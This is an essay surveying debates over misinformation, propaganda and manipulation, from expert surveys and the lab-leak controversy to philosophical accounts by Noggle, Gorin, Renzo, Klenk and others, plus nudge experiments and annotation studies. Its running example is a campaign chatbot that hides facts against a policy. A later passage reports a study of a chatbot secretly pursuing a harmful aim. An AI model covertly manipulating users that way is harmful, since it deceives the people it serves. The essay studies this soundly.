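After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, people began to use the word "misinformation" to express much of the worry they had once expressed with "propaganda". Researchers usually use "misinformation" to mean false or misleading information, and many call deliberate falsehoods "disinformation".

The social scientist Brian Martin, in *What's Wrong with Misinformation?*, examined four papers on Covid misinformation, most of them chosen because they were highly cited. None discussed struggles over who decides what counts as misinformation. The most cited was a survey of 4,400 people in five countries, which took its false statements from a World Health Organization page about myths. The researchers looked for reasons people were "susceptible" to misinformation but didn't ask why others believed what was correct. Martin thinks this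 one-sided approach turns researchers into supporters of current orthodoxy and hides disagreements about values, such as how to weigh the danger of infection against the benefit to children of going to school. He concludes that "misinformation" is a loaded term and a pretext for censorship.

Some of Martin's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. One of the statements the survey classed as false was that the virus had been bioengineered in a military laboratory in Wuhan. Martin compares this with the theory, which later gained credibility, that the virus escaped by accident from a civilian laboratory there. Another statement classed as false was that gargling salt water or lemon juice reduces the risk of infection, and he cites a later study in which rinsing with bicarbonate of soda shortened infections. He admits that these are different claims, but if so, the later findings don't show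 that the researchers had classed any true statement as false.

Dan Williams, the philosopher who described a market in rationalizations, makes a better argument in Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Misinformation*, where he presents the field with a dilemma. If misinformation means outright fabrications, such as the story that the Pope had endorsed Trump, experts can identify it fairly easily, but it is rare and mostly reaches people who already agree with it. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 paper that put fake news of this kind at 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet.

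If misinformation includes true but selective reports, it is common and probably influential. Accurate stories about vaccine-related deaths, for instance, can make vaccines seem far more dangerous than they are. But respected institutions also mislead people in this way, and deciding which context is missing leaves a lot of room for bias. Mounk recalls a study suggesting that parts of New York City might become uninhabitable by 2100. Few or no people lived in those areas, but a magazine illustrated the story with the Empire State Building under water.

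Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023), in *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, surveyed 150 academics and found that they disagreed about what counts as misinformation. Of these, 43% defined it as false and misleading information, and another 30% defined it as false and misleading information spread unintentionally. Large majorities counted pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and lies as misinformation and excluded satire. But 72% of psychologists counted propaganda, compared with 36% of political scientists, and 64% of psychologists counted hyperpartisan headlines, compared with 23% of political scientists. Some of this disagreement may be over what "hyperpartisan" means. Despite these disagreements, 63% of the experts favoured removing misinformation.

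The experts leaned left politically. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation* recommends surveying more right-of-center scholars, partly in the hope that both parties could then support the same policies. A wider sample would also help test the label theory. Altay and colleagues found differences between disciplines, but their sample included too few conservatives to show whether conservatives would draw the boundary elsewhere.

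### The struggle over authority

*Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025) develops the critics' case most fully. It describes three coalitions. "Incumbents" are governments, universities, established media and fact-checkers, who see misinformation as a threat to democracy. "Challengers", mostly politicians and media figures of the populist right, say the incumbents want to censor them. "Skeptics" are mainly scholars who share the incumbents' liberal values but distrust their confidence. The article concludes that disputes over particular posts are proxy fights over who may set the rules of public debate.

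Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, is one of the skeptics. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* cites him when it argues that incumbents have an interest in accusing populists of disinformation even when the evidence is uncertain. It also cites work by him and his colleagues that questions whether conspiracy theories have become more common.

Authority matters most where outsiders can't check the evidence. Anyone can dispute whether a claim is false, but identifying who is behind a group of accounts takes private data. Hamilton 68, a project set up to expose Russian disinformation, mistook conservative American accounts for Russian bots. Twitter's head of safety objected inside the company, but the public learned of this only after Elon Musk bought Twitter and released internal documents.

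The best-known mistake was about where Covid came from. Public health experts called the idea of a laboratory leak a conspiracy theory, and Facebook and Twitter removed or demoted posts about it. There was only circumstantial evidence for either a leak or an origin in Wuhan's animal market, and many who had dismissed the leak later accepted that both were plausible.

These cases show that people use the word "misinformation" to attack opponents, but not that this is its only use. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* studies how people argue about misinformation and deliberately leaves open whether they apply the word correctly. Judging that the experts made a mistake about the laboratory leak requires a standard other than power. They were much more certain than their evidence allowed, which would have been just as much a mistake if nobody had challenged them.

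### Definitions that anyone can apply to her own side

One way to answer the critic is to supply such a standard. In *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, Godber and Origgi (2023) judge persuasion by whether it sufficiently engages people's ability to deliberate and whether it works against their interest in having true beliefs. Legitimate persuaders may appeal to emotion as long as they also give reasons. In a French advertisement from 2020, a family ignores physical distancing rules to celebrate an elderly woman's birthday, and days later she is in hospital. The music and pictures make viewers feel a real risk.

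Their example of propaganda is a Facebook campaign from the same year, in which Chinese state media praised the government's openness about the pandemic. The authorities had in fact suppressed early reports of the outbreak, and they changed the criteria for counting cases eight times between January and April. One need not prefer the French government to the Chinese one to see that the campaign served its sponsor by giving people a false picture.

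The account is less even-handed about persuasion for the audience's own good. Suppose officials say that "a gradual reopening will save lives" because they expect this to persuade better than "an abrupt reopening will cost lives". Godber and Origgi deny that this is manipulation, partly because the officials are trying to benefit the public. But people who want an immediate reopening also think they are benefiting the public. Godber and Origgi's other argument, that the officials give reasons people can evaluate, would be a safer defence on its own.

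*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* rejects neutral definitions such as the Institute's, which would also cover a scientist honestly trying to convince her colleagues. It revises a definition by the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross, so that a communication is propaganda if it meets four conditions:

- It conveys a message that is false, misleading, inappropriate or unwarranted, even if only by implication.
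- A social or political institution, organisation or cause uses it to persuade people for direct political ends.
- The audience is a socially significant group.
- Its producers know that the message is defective, or should know.

The first condition covers more than false statements. About a year before the Rwandan genocide, the politician Léon Mugesera repeatedly told a Hutu audience not to let themselves "be invaded". A command can't be false, but this one presupposed that the Tutsis were invaders. The condition also covers unemotional messages. Tobacco companies, for example, disputed the link between smoking and cancer in sober, scientific-sounding language.

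Under the last condition, a sincere Nazi who designs an antisemitic poster is a propagandist because he should have known better. But a politician who carefully reports the climate science of 2022 is not, even if scientists discover decades later that part of it was wrong.

In 2011, protesters outside the Wisconsin state capitol sang songs against a budget bill proposed by Scott Walker, the Republican governor. Ross thought the songs had "propaganda power" but were, on the whole, epistemically sound. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* replies that their soundness can't depend on whether we sympathise with the singers. One lyric called Walker a puppet, which Ross herself admitted was not very fair to him. Under the paper's definition, that is enough to make the lyric propaganda, even if the protesters were right about the bill.

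So propaganda can be defined without favouring a side. It is harder to guarantee that people will apply the definition fairly, because somebody has to decide what a speaker should have known. In 2020 many experts would have said that anyone who suggested a laboratory leak should have known better.

Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, defend research on misinformation but accept several of the complaints about it. They want researchers to state in each study what they count as misleading and why, because some findings seem to conflict only when studies define misinformation differently. A study that counted false claims from unreliable clickbait sites found that the average person sees very little misinformation, whereas work that includes hyperpartisan content finds much larger effects. They also want researchers to ask narrower questions. A researcher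 might study how misinformation reaches a particular community of migrants whom foreign governments are trying to influence, rather than whether it shapes public opinion.

This answers Williams well as far as research is concerned, because a scientist can choose a definition for one study and readers can allow for it. A law or a platform's rule, however, needs a single definition for everyone it affects, and Williams is mainly worried about cases like these. He doesn't mind if citizens and journalists use the word loosely, but he objects when experts use a vague category to announce scientific findings or when policymakers use one to restrict speech.

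### From biased accusers to biased enforcers

Accusations of witchcraft and arson have both been useful against enemies and unpopular neighbours. Nobody blighted a crop by magic, but some people did burn down barns. The accusers may have been equally biased in both cases, so we have to look at what the accused did to find out which word described something real.

The critic's third step therefore doesn't follow from the first two. The story about the Pope was false, whatever the motives of the people who said so. If a campaign forges a letter from its opponent, its supporters may refuse to call this manipulation, but the letter is still a forgery. Experiments can measure how much people's verdicts on a tactic depend on which party used it, but even a large difference would be a fact about the people judging rather than about the tactic.

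Unequal use of a word does not prove bias either. Williams thinks that falsehoods on the American populist right are far more brazen than those of established institutions. If so, a fair fact-checker would criticise the populist right more often. Miller defended the Institute similarly by saying that 90% of propaganda was reactionary, though he had an obvious interest in believing it. To test either defence, one would have to compare similar cases, for instance by checking whether the Institute treated a New Deal pamphlet the same way as a business pamphlet that used the same device.

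Bias matters much more when the accuser can also punish. A writer can reply if a columnist wrongly calls their article misinformation, but if a platform wrongly removes it, fewer people see the evidence that would expose the mistake. Governments can do worse, and Pasquetto and colleagues report that they have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* warns that vague definitions make it easy for policymakers to silence their opponents.

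People who give the authorities this power also can't be sure who will hold it later. In 1939 Miller offered the Institute's research on American fascists to Martin Dies's House committee, which had begun by looking for pro-Nazi propaganda. The committee became more interested in Communists, and by February 1941 it was investigating the Institute.

Leaving all speech alone is not neutral either, because it benefits whoever lies most. A reasonable compromise is to define the offence more narrowly the less people trust the judge. Forged documents and invented quotations are suitable for enforcement by a court, a platform or a regulator of AI companies, because outsiders can verify that they are fake. Selective but accurate reports are much less suitable, because an official would have to decide which of the missing facts mattered, and that is often what the two sides are arguing about.

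## Accounts that keep the line

Nearly everyone agrees on what is wrong with forging a letter. It is harder to say what a forger has in common with a friend who sulks or a campaign that leaves out half the facts, and why the same complaint doesn't apply to a job applicant in a good suit. Philosophers who have tried include Robert Noggle, Moti Gorin, Massimo Renzo and Michael Klenk, as well as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write together about online technology. All of them can grant that non-rational influence is everywhere, but they reject the other premise of the ubiquity objection, that such influence is what makes an act manipulative.

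### The passenger on the crowded train

Some defenders of nudges think nobody needs a theory of what separates persuasion from manipulation. A surgeon has to word a risk somehow, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, where customers are more likely to pick it. Since neither can avoid influencing people, these defenders say, choosing the influence on purpose isn't manipulative. A sceptic can extend this argument to all persuasion. Every speaker has to use some tone and put her points in some order, so she may as well choose the ones that work best.

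The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, a passenger on a crowded subway train who takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the closing door. The crowd made it inevitable that people would bump into the rival by accident, but not that Jones would push him off the train. Similarly, people are always under some accidental non-rational influence, but this doesn't entitle anyone to influence them that way deliberately. Renzo and the philosopher Thomas Douglas have made similar arguments.

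A sceptic may object that Jones could have stood still, whereas the surgeon can't describe the operation without choosing words. But suppose Jones has to make way for a pushchair and will bump somebody whichever way he steps. If he steps to the left because his rival is standing there, beside the closing door, he is still to blame, because he could have chosen the direction for a better reason. Similarly, the surgeon could give both figures, or pick the wording that patients understand best instead of the one that wins consent.

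But the story doesn't show that aiming an unavoidable influence is always wrong. If Jones used the jostling to steer a child away from the closing door, nobody would complain. Whether he acted wrongly depends on how he used the jostling, not on whether some bumping was going to happen anyway. Philosophers who defend a line between persuasion and manipulation disagree about which features of that use matter.

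### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the image of a manipulator who adjusts someone's "psychological levers". The main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings:

- A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to her situation.
- A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do.
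- An emotion should fit the facts. It should also draw attention to things in proportion to their importance, as fear draws attention to an approaching tornado.

On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. For example, while Jack and his partner Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her that her employer may be about to lay people off, because she will be easier to bully if she is anxious. What he says is true, and she may be right to worry about her job, but the lay-offs have nothing to do with the holidays. In another example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where they eat. It is her turn, and he sulks. She already knows what he wants, so she learns nothing new from his sulking. He is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than they deserve.

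On Noggle's account, moving a lever *towards* its ideal setting isn't manipulative, even if the influencer gives no reasons. He imagines someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will feel sad enough to take their suffering as seriously as he should. He also mentions a psychologist who uses conditioning to help a patient want to do what the patient already thinks he has reason to do. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and says that his account draws "a principled distinction" between it and manipulation. If he is right, the ubiquity objection fails, because the same non-rational method can be manipulative in some cases and not in others.

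The ideals that count are the influencer's own, so manipulation is much like lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. Whether the surgeon manipulates her patient therefore depends on what she thinks of his fears. She is counselling him if she says "90% survive" because she thinks the word "die" would frighten him more than a 10% risk warrants, but she is manipulating him if she thinks he ought to consider the risk of death and hopes her wording will keep him from doing so.

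We can treat the campaign that set up the chatbot as the influencer and leave aside whether a machine can intend anything. Noggle's ideal for belief requires attention to *all* the relevant truths, so a deliberate omission can be manipulative. One of his examples is a charity scam that doesn't tell donors how much of their money goes to large salaries for the people who run it. A campaign that hides facts it knows to be relevant is doing much the same. But on this account, a campaign that omits facts it sincerely believes would only mislead voters is not manipulating anyone. Breakey disagrees, and calls almost exactly this behaviour rational manipulation.

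Noggle's account also implies that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority isn't manipulating anyone, since the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and thinks the racist is guilty of something else, possibly something worse, just as someone who honestly preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. This is consistent, but it has the odd result that if a cynic and a true believer give the same speech to the same crowd and arouse the same unfounded fear, only the cynic has manipulated anyone.

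### Pressure and weakness of will

The idea of leading people astray fits Iago better than it fits a teenager who nags for a phone, because the teenager's parents needn't end up with a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts *akratically*, that is, against their own judgment out of weakness of will. This claim became part of the Mistake Account, which he defends in a 2025 book.

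Suppose a mother has decided that her son shouldn't have a phone yet, and a week of his nagging hasn't changed her mind. Saying yes would stop the nagging at once, and the relief becomes so tempting that she gives in, although she knows she shouldn't. Her mistake is in her choice, not her beliefs. Noggle had already treated temptation this way in 1996, with the example of Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. The Mistake Account extends the idea to pressure. It can therefore explain why such different tactics are both called manipulation, since Iago and the son both get what they want by inducing a mistake.

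On this account, the surgeon manipulates her patient if her wording works by making him overlook the one death in ten. But a patient who hears "10% die" may panic and refuse an operation he would have chosen on calmer reflection, and for him the other wording prevents a mistake. So we can't classify the surgeon's wording without knowing which decision would be mistaken. The chatbot is easier to classify. Even if the driving charge is a good idea, the chatbot's omissions gave the voter a mistaken view of how strong the case for it is.

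The Mistake Account is weakest when giving in is sensible. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but he is intimidated and agrees because doing so should improve his relationship with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors regard this as manipulation. Yet if the patient will depend on this doctor for years, staying on good terms may well be his best choice, in which case he hasn't shown any weakness of will.

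Noggle could reply that in such a case the doctor has changed the patient's options instead of tampering with the patient's mind, so the tactic belongs with threats and bargains. But he would then have to say the same about much emotional blackmail, because its victims are often right that refusing would be worse for them than giving in. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle acknowledges that his claim about weakness of will may not be convincing and refers readers to Cohen's 2025 book on this point.

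Cohen raises a different objection in "On Noggle's 'Mistake Account'" (2026), written for their debate in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Cohen questions whether mistakes have the right sort of badness to explain this. For example, a traveller may miss her train because she misread the timetable, or because a jealous colleague tricked her about the time. She gets the time wrong and misses the train in both cases, but only in the second will she feel that someone has violated her trust. Noggle might answer that a broken leg is equally bad whether you fell or somebody pushed you, and that a person who pushes you wrongs you by deliberately causing something bad. That answer seems reasonable, but it means that the badness of the mistake is only part of the explanation, and the rest comes from what the colleague did and why.

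Cohen's objection gives the sceptic little support, because it concerns why manipulation is bad. Even if it succeeds, manipulation could still differ from persuasion in that it induces a mistake. The doubt about weakness of will is a more serious problem for the line, since it suggests that some manipulation involves no mistake.

### Influence that ignores reasons

Gorin defines manipulation by its method instead of the state it is meant to produce. He calls it a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A process tracks reasons if it changes when they change. For example, a doctor's influence tracks reasons if she recommends a drug because its trials went well and would stop if a new trial went badly. A salesman who praises whichever car earns him the most commission isn't tracking reasons. Gorin adds that manipulators needn't bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.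 James uses good arguments to talk his cousin Jacques out of his faith so that he can inherit Jacques's money, but presumably he would have used bad ones if they had worked better.

By this test the chatbot clearly manipulates, since the campaign would leave out the facts against the charge however strong they were. The result for the surgeon is mixed. She recommends the operation because it is best for this patient, and she would change her mind if his test results changed. But "90% survive" would be just as reassuring if the operation had a better alternative. Gorin's definition alone doesn't settle whether we should assess her recommendation as a whole or only her choice of words.

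Defence lawyers are a problem for Gorin. A lawyer argues for acquittal whether or not her client is guilty, so her advocacy deliberately fails to track the reasons for acquitting him. But if she makes only sound arguments, in open court, few people would say that she manipulates the jury. Gorin could reply that sound arguments are enough to clear her, but then they also clear James. He could say instead that the jury knows a lawyer's job is to argue for her client, whereas Jacques did not know what James was trying to do. This is more plausible, but it distinguishes the lawyer from James by how open they are, not by whether they track reasons.

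Renzo thinks that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's attempt to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. He insists that the manipulator exploits her ability to reason rather than bypassing it. In an earlier paper about manipulation in war, Renzo observes that governments sometimes conceal the real aims of a war, such as financial or strategic advantage, because they couldn't easily win support for it otherwise. Suppose a man enlists because his government has convinced him that his country is in danger. The deception works only because he cares whether his country is in danger and tries to act on his reasons.

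The chatbot fits Renzo's description well, because the campaign relies on the voter to weigh the arguments carefully while it controls which arguments he has to weigh. The clause about wrong reasons matters in the surgeon's case. If the operation is the patient's best option but he consents only because "90%" sounded comforting, he does the right thing for the wrong reason. If the surgeon meant that to happen, she manipulated him. But if she would have been just as happy for him to weigh the risk of death and then consent, it is less clear that she wanted him to fall short in any way.

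This clause also lets Renzo deal with manipulation meant to benefit the person being manipulated. Tonya, who has left an abusive partner, has good reason to stay away from him. If Irving plays on her emotions to stop her going back, he gets her to do what she should, but for the wrong reason. Renzo says Irving's kindness doesn't excuse him entirely, because he imposes an end on her, even if that end is her own happiness.

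Requiring intention, though, excludes people who aren't aware of what they are trying to do. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. In Manne's story, Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. On a strict reading of Renzo's definition, she isn't manipulating them. Renzo could allow for unconscious intentions, but then it would be very hard to tell who had them.

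Klenk thinks that manipulators are careless, in that they use a method of influence while disregarding whether it reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel as they wish. Joan counts as a manipulator if she never asks herself whether her relatives have any reason to feel guilty, so Klenk doesn't need to know what she secretly intends. A surgeon who tells patients that "90% survive" is careless in this sense if she says it only because it wins consent, but not if she says it because her patients understand it best.

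Klenk's condition fits the chatbot less well than it seems to. Everything the chatbot tells the voter is a genuine reason to support the charge. If the campaign has checked that each fact is true and relevant, it has considered whether its method reveals reasons for the view it wants him to hold, even though it has made sure he sees no other reasons. Klenk could require a persuader to care about the reasons on both sides, but few lawyers or campaigners would pass that test.

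In other cases, the condition is too strict. A man who compliments his wife to cheer her up after a hard day probably hasn't asked himself whether the compliment gives her a reason to be cheerful. He has disregarded the question, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating her.

### Hidden influence and open nagging

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't conscious of it and, in their words, "couldn't easily become aware of" it. This explains well why the defence lawyer seems innocent and James doesn't. It also avoids a difficulty for the other theories, because an observer can ask whether an influence is hidden without asking whether anyone's reasons are good.

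The influence of the surgeon's wording is hidden from a patient who has never heard of framing effects, but a patient who is a statistician might notice it at once. So on this account the same sentence manipulates one patient and not another, which may be right. The chatbot conceals its omissions, but it is debatable whether the voter could easily notice them. He could look up the arguments against the charge in a minute, but only if it occurred to him that something was missing.

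But much manipulation isn't hidden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard not to notice. The philosopher Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators always hide their *intentions*, even when the influence is obvious. That fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not the teenager, who has made it clear that he wants a phone. Gregory Whitfield makes a weaker claim, that a manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and allow him to deny them. But the teenager's nagging would work just as well, and seem just as manipulative, if he couldn't deny anything.

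Susser and his co-authors could reply that nagging is objectionable because it wears people down, which is a separate complaint from manipulation. This reply might not weaken their account much, since their subject is technology, but apps can also nag openly, for example by asking users every morning to turn on notifications.

Plenty of hidden influence also bothers nobody. A host who dims the lights so that his guests talk more quietly influences them without their noticing. To explain why he is harmless, we would probably have to say that he isn't getting them to do anything they have reason not to do, and that brings back the question of which reasons are good ones.

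### Whose standard of good reasons?

A sceptic can now raise that question about most of these theories, because they define manipulation in terms of mistakes, ideals or reasons, all of which people dispute. Someone who supports the driving charge and someone who opposes it will probably disagree about which facts are relevant and how much traffic pollution ought to worry us. Each can still use Noggle's definition or Renzo's to accuse the other side of manipulation, so the philosophers seem only to have replaced a dispute about the word "manipulation" with one about the terms that define it.

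Noggle makes a version of this complaint about Gorin and Renzo in an encyclopedia entry. He asks which reasons they mean, since philosophers distinguish objective from subjective reasons and moral from prudential ones, among others. But the same question arises for Noggle. A patient who refuses an operation out of fear may be making a medical mistake while being entirely faithful to his own values.

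In 1996 Noggle considered three possible standards: an objective one, the target's and the influencer's. He found the objective standard unpromising because nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant to a situation, and reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or mere annoyance. He chose the influencer's standard, partly to keep the parallel with lying and partly because the influencer always knows what she considers true and appropriate. It makes little sense, he argued, to prohibit people from doing something if they can't tell when they are doing it. Claudia Mills similarly describes manipulators as people who present reasons they know are bad as if they were good. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share.

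The influencer's standard is a good answer to the sceptic because two people who disagree about the driving charge can still agree on whether a campaigner believes her own arguments. The rival candidates' consultant teaches both campaigns to make voters fear their neighbours' contempt. If neither candidate thinks this contempt is a good reason to vote for anyone, both are manipulating the voters, whichever of them deserves to win.

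But this standard is lenient towards people who deceive themselves. A campaigner who talks himself into believing the awkward facts are irrelevant stops being a manipulator, although nothing has changed for the voters. The standard is also hard for others to apply. If Smith makes Jones angry, Noggle says, we can't tell whether Smith acted manipulatively unless we know how angry he thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is and what effect he expects to have. Noggle therefore recommends encouraging people to feel guilty about their own manipulation rather than setting up a system of blame or punishment. He notes that we are most likely to know such things about friends and family, but with them there are usually better remedies than blame.

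Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that Noggle's standard can't ignore whether the influencer's beliefs are valid. Noggle leaves it unclear whether an influencer must make any effort to see things from the other person's position before deciding what is ideal for that person, and Werner thinks the influencer must. A racist who had never considered what his listeners' situation warranted could then no longer claim to be counselling them. But a racist might still meet this requirement by carefully imagining himself in his listeners' place and reaching the conclusion he expected, that they ought to be afraid.

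An objective standard deals with both kinds of fanatic. On Jason Hanna's view, and perhaps also Sunstein's, influence is manipulative when the belief, emotion or reason it introduces really is faulty. The racist's speech then counts as manipulative because the fear is unfounded, whatever he thinks. Without a further condition, however, the standard also counts honest errors as manipulation. A doctor who frightened her patients about a food that later research found to be harmless would have manipulated them. Requiring intention, as Renzo does, or carelessness, as Klenk does, would clear her.

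The more serious difficulty is that a fallible person has to apply the objective standard. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe various sales and marketing practices as manipulative. The critic Sarah Skwire thinks they do so because the people targeted make choices that seem to Akerlof and Shiller too irrational to explain any other way. She accuses them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than themselves. If she is right, they have mistaken their own tastes for an objective standard. A sceptic would expect this to happen, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about which purchases are mistakes.

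Noggle rejected the target's own standard because an influencer may not know what it is. That seems too quick, because she can often find out or guess well. The surgeon can ask her patient whether he would like to hear both figures, and hardly any voter would say he wanted a general assistant to hide the best arguments against the charge. Iago also fails this test, since Othello badly wants to know the truth about his wife. The target's standard also answers Skwire's complaint, because it uses shoppers' own values to determine whether they have made a mistake. It works badly for people whose standards are themselves the problem. The racist's speech may be acceptable by the standards of a crowd that already hates a minority.

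Barnhill suggests that people aren't consistent about whose standard they use, so ordinary usage probably won't settle which one to apply. In many cases the choice makes no difference. Iago and the two frightening campaigns, for example, fail by all three standards. The standards give different answers mainly when a persuader is sincere and may be wrong, as with a campaign that believes the facts against the driving charge are misleading. That campaign passes by its own standard but fails by the standard of a voter who would rather judge those facts for himself, and an observer can establish that failure without having an opinion about the charge. By an objective standard, the verdict depends on whether the facts do count against the charge, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

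## Whether people agree on what counts as manipulation

Supporters and opponents of the driving charge may disagree about whether a chatbot that argues for it is manipulative, because they may apply different standards of good reasons. Experiments could test how often people disagree about manipulation, and who disagrees with whom. If the concept is vague, as Ackerman and Cohen think, people should disagree mainly about borderline cases, and how they vote shouldn't predict their verdicts. If "manipulation" is a label for the other side's persuasion, people should split along party lines, except when they can't tell whose cause the persuasion serves.

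### The same nudge for different causes

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested this with nudges. They had noticed that worries about mind control came mostly from the left when David Cameron's Conservative government took up nudging in Britain, but mostly from the right when Barack Obama's administration did the same in the United States.

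In the first experiment, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as automatic enrolment or telling people what most others do. The researchers paired each nudge with a randomly chosen example of how officials could use it, such as to get more poor people to claim food stamps or more rich people to claim a tax break. They told participants to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a general approach to policy. Participants rated how much they supported and opposed it and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it, and the researchers averaged the six ratings.

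Participants didn't manage to set the example aside, and rated the same nudge more favourably when the example suited their politics. The researchers estimated the difference at 0.62 standard deviations for people who called themselves very liberal, and at 0.26 in the opposite direction for those who called themselves very conservative. (If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.62 standard deviations lifts an average rating above about 73% of the others.) Moderates showed less bias.

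A second experiment, with 355 adults, also kept the policy the same. Participants read about a law that encourages companies to enrol their staff in pension plans automatically. The Bush and Obama administrations had both enforced it, but some participants heard only about Bush's and others only about Obama's. Very liberal participants thought better of automatic enrolment when they heard about Obama's administration, by about 0.51 standard deviations, and very conservative ones thought better of it when they heard about Bush's, by about 0.60. The result was only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis includes 73 people whom the researchers left out because they already knew of the law.

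Experience in government did not prevent these differences. Among 107 senior officials and 48 city mayors, the estimated differences at the political extremes were between 0.73 and 1.00 standard deviations, although the mayors' result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the first two experiments, some participants rated nudges without seeing a partisan example or a president's name. Their politics had no detectable relation to their ratings (correlations of 0.00 and −0.06). So liberals and conservatives don't seem to disagree about nudging as a method, and their verdicts diverged only when they learned whose purposes it served, as the label theory predicts.

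The experiments are weaker evidence about what people call "manipulative", because the researchers averaged answers to that question with five others, and someone can oppose a policy tool without thinking it manipulative. Nudges are also borderline cases of manipulation at best. Hardly anyone thinks automatic pension enrolment resembles what Iago does to Othello, so the results don't show that people would excuse a forged letter from their own side.

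Some participants also had objections that didn't depend on party. Those who distrusted government intervention in general rated all the nudges somewhat lower, even when they saw no examples. Their objection was principled in the sense that it applied to food stamps and tax breaks alike. But once people saw examples, their opinion of the policy goal predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as their general distrust did.

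Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the same nudge from both sides of politics together, so that they notice when they are judging the goal rather than the nudge. A regulator could do the same with a campaign tactic by asking people to judge it in two leaflets for opposing candidates.

### What ordinary people notice

Researchers have rarely asked people directly what they count as manipulation. Klenk (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* and found only one series of studies that did so explicitly, by the psychologists Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis. Their participants' views of how much manipulation affects people, and how morally serious it is, varied with the context. This variation is consistent with manipulation being a vague concept, but a label theorist can say that the speaker's politics is part of the context.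 Klenk lists as an open question whether politics affects how people tell manipulation from other influence.

*IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), a Polish dataset about influence on teenagers, provides more detailed judgments. An AI model wrote short scenes and posts, which people then checked and often edited. Five people labelled each of the 1,021 texts: a teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. They looked for social influence of every kind, including flattery, guilt and appeals to authority, so their labels cover more than manipulation.

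In one scene, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously if he goes to school in ripped jeans. The teenager and the communication expert who labelled the scene both found the influence clearly visible and the mother's intention openly expressed. But the teenager thought she wanted Kuba to conform and stop expressing himself, and rated the likely consequences as significant. The expert thought she wanted him to take better care of his appearance, though partly by making him afraid of how others would treat him, and rated the consequences as moderate. The scene doesn't involve party politics, although a teenager may well sympathise more with Kuba than an adult does.

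Others also influence what people see as manipulative. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim. Some saw labels during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. Those people rated the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards its aim.

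The chatbot was manipulative, so these participants may simply have learned something true. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have turned against an honest chatbot with the same labels, which is the main question for a critic of political labels. In an earlier round of interviews, one person who saw the labels recalled "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". This somewhat resembles Cohen's view that people see an influence as manipulation before they can say which features make it so.

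### How much trained annotators agree

Much more evidence comes from researchers who want software to detect manipulation. They need people, called annotators, to label examples by hand, and they usually check whether different annotators choose the same labels. A simple percentage would be misleading, because even people who labelled at random would often agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which has nothing to do with the philosopher Shlomo Cohen:

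kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call half of 100 dialogues manipulative. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of annotators. By a common rule of thumb, values above about 0.6 are "substantial" and those above about 0.8 "almost perfect". For comparison, *SPOT* (2025) reached 0.80 with three annotators, though it concerns critical interventions in French online conversations, not manipulation.

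The datasets on manipulation and related influence differ a good deal:

- *CLAIM* (2025) covers courtroom dialogues. The researchers labelled the dialogues themselves, and checked their agreement on 100 of them.
- *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) covers the manipulation of information in recorded conversations. Two graduate students relabelled 100 samples without seeing each other's answers.
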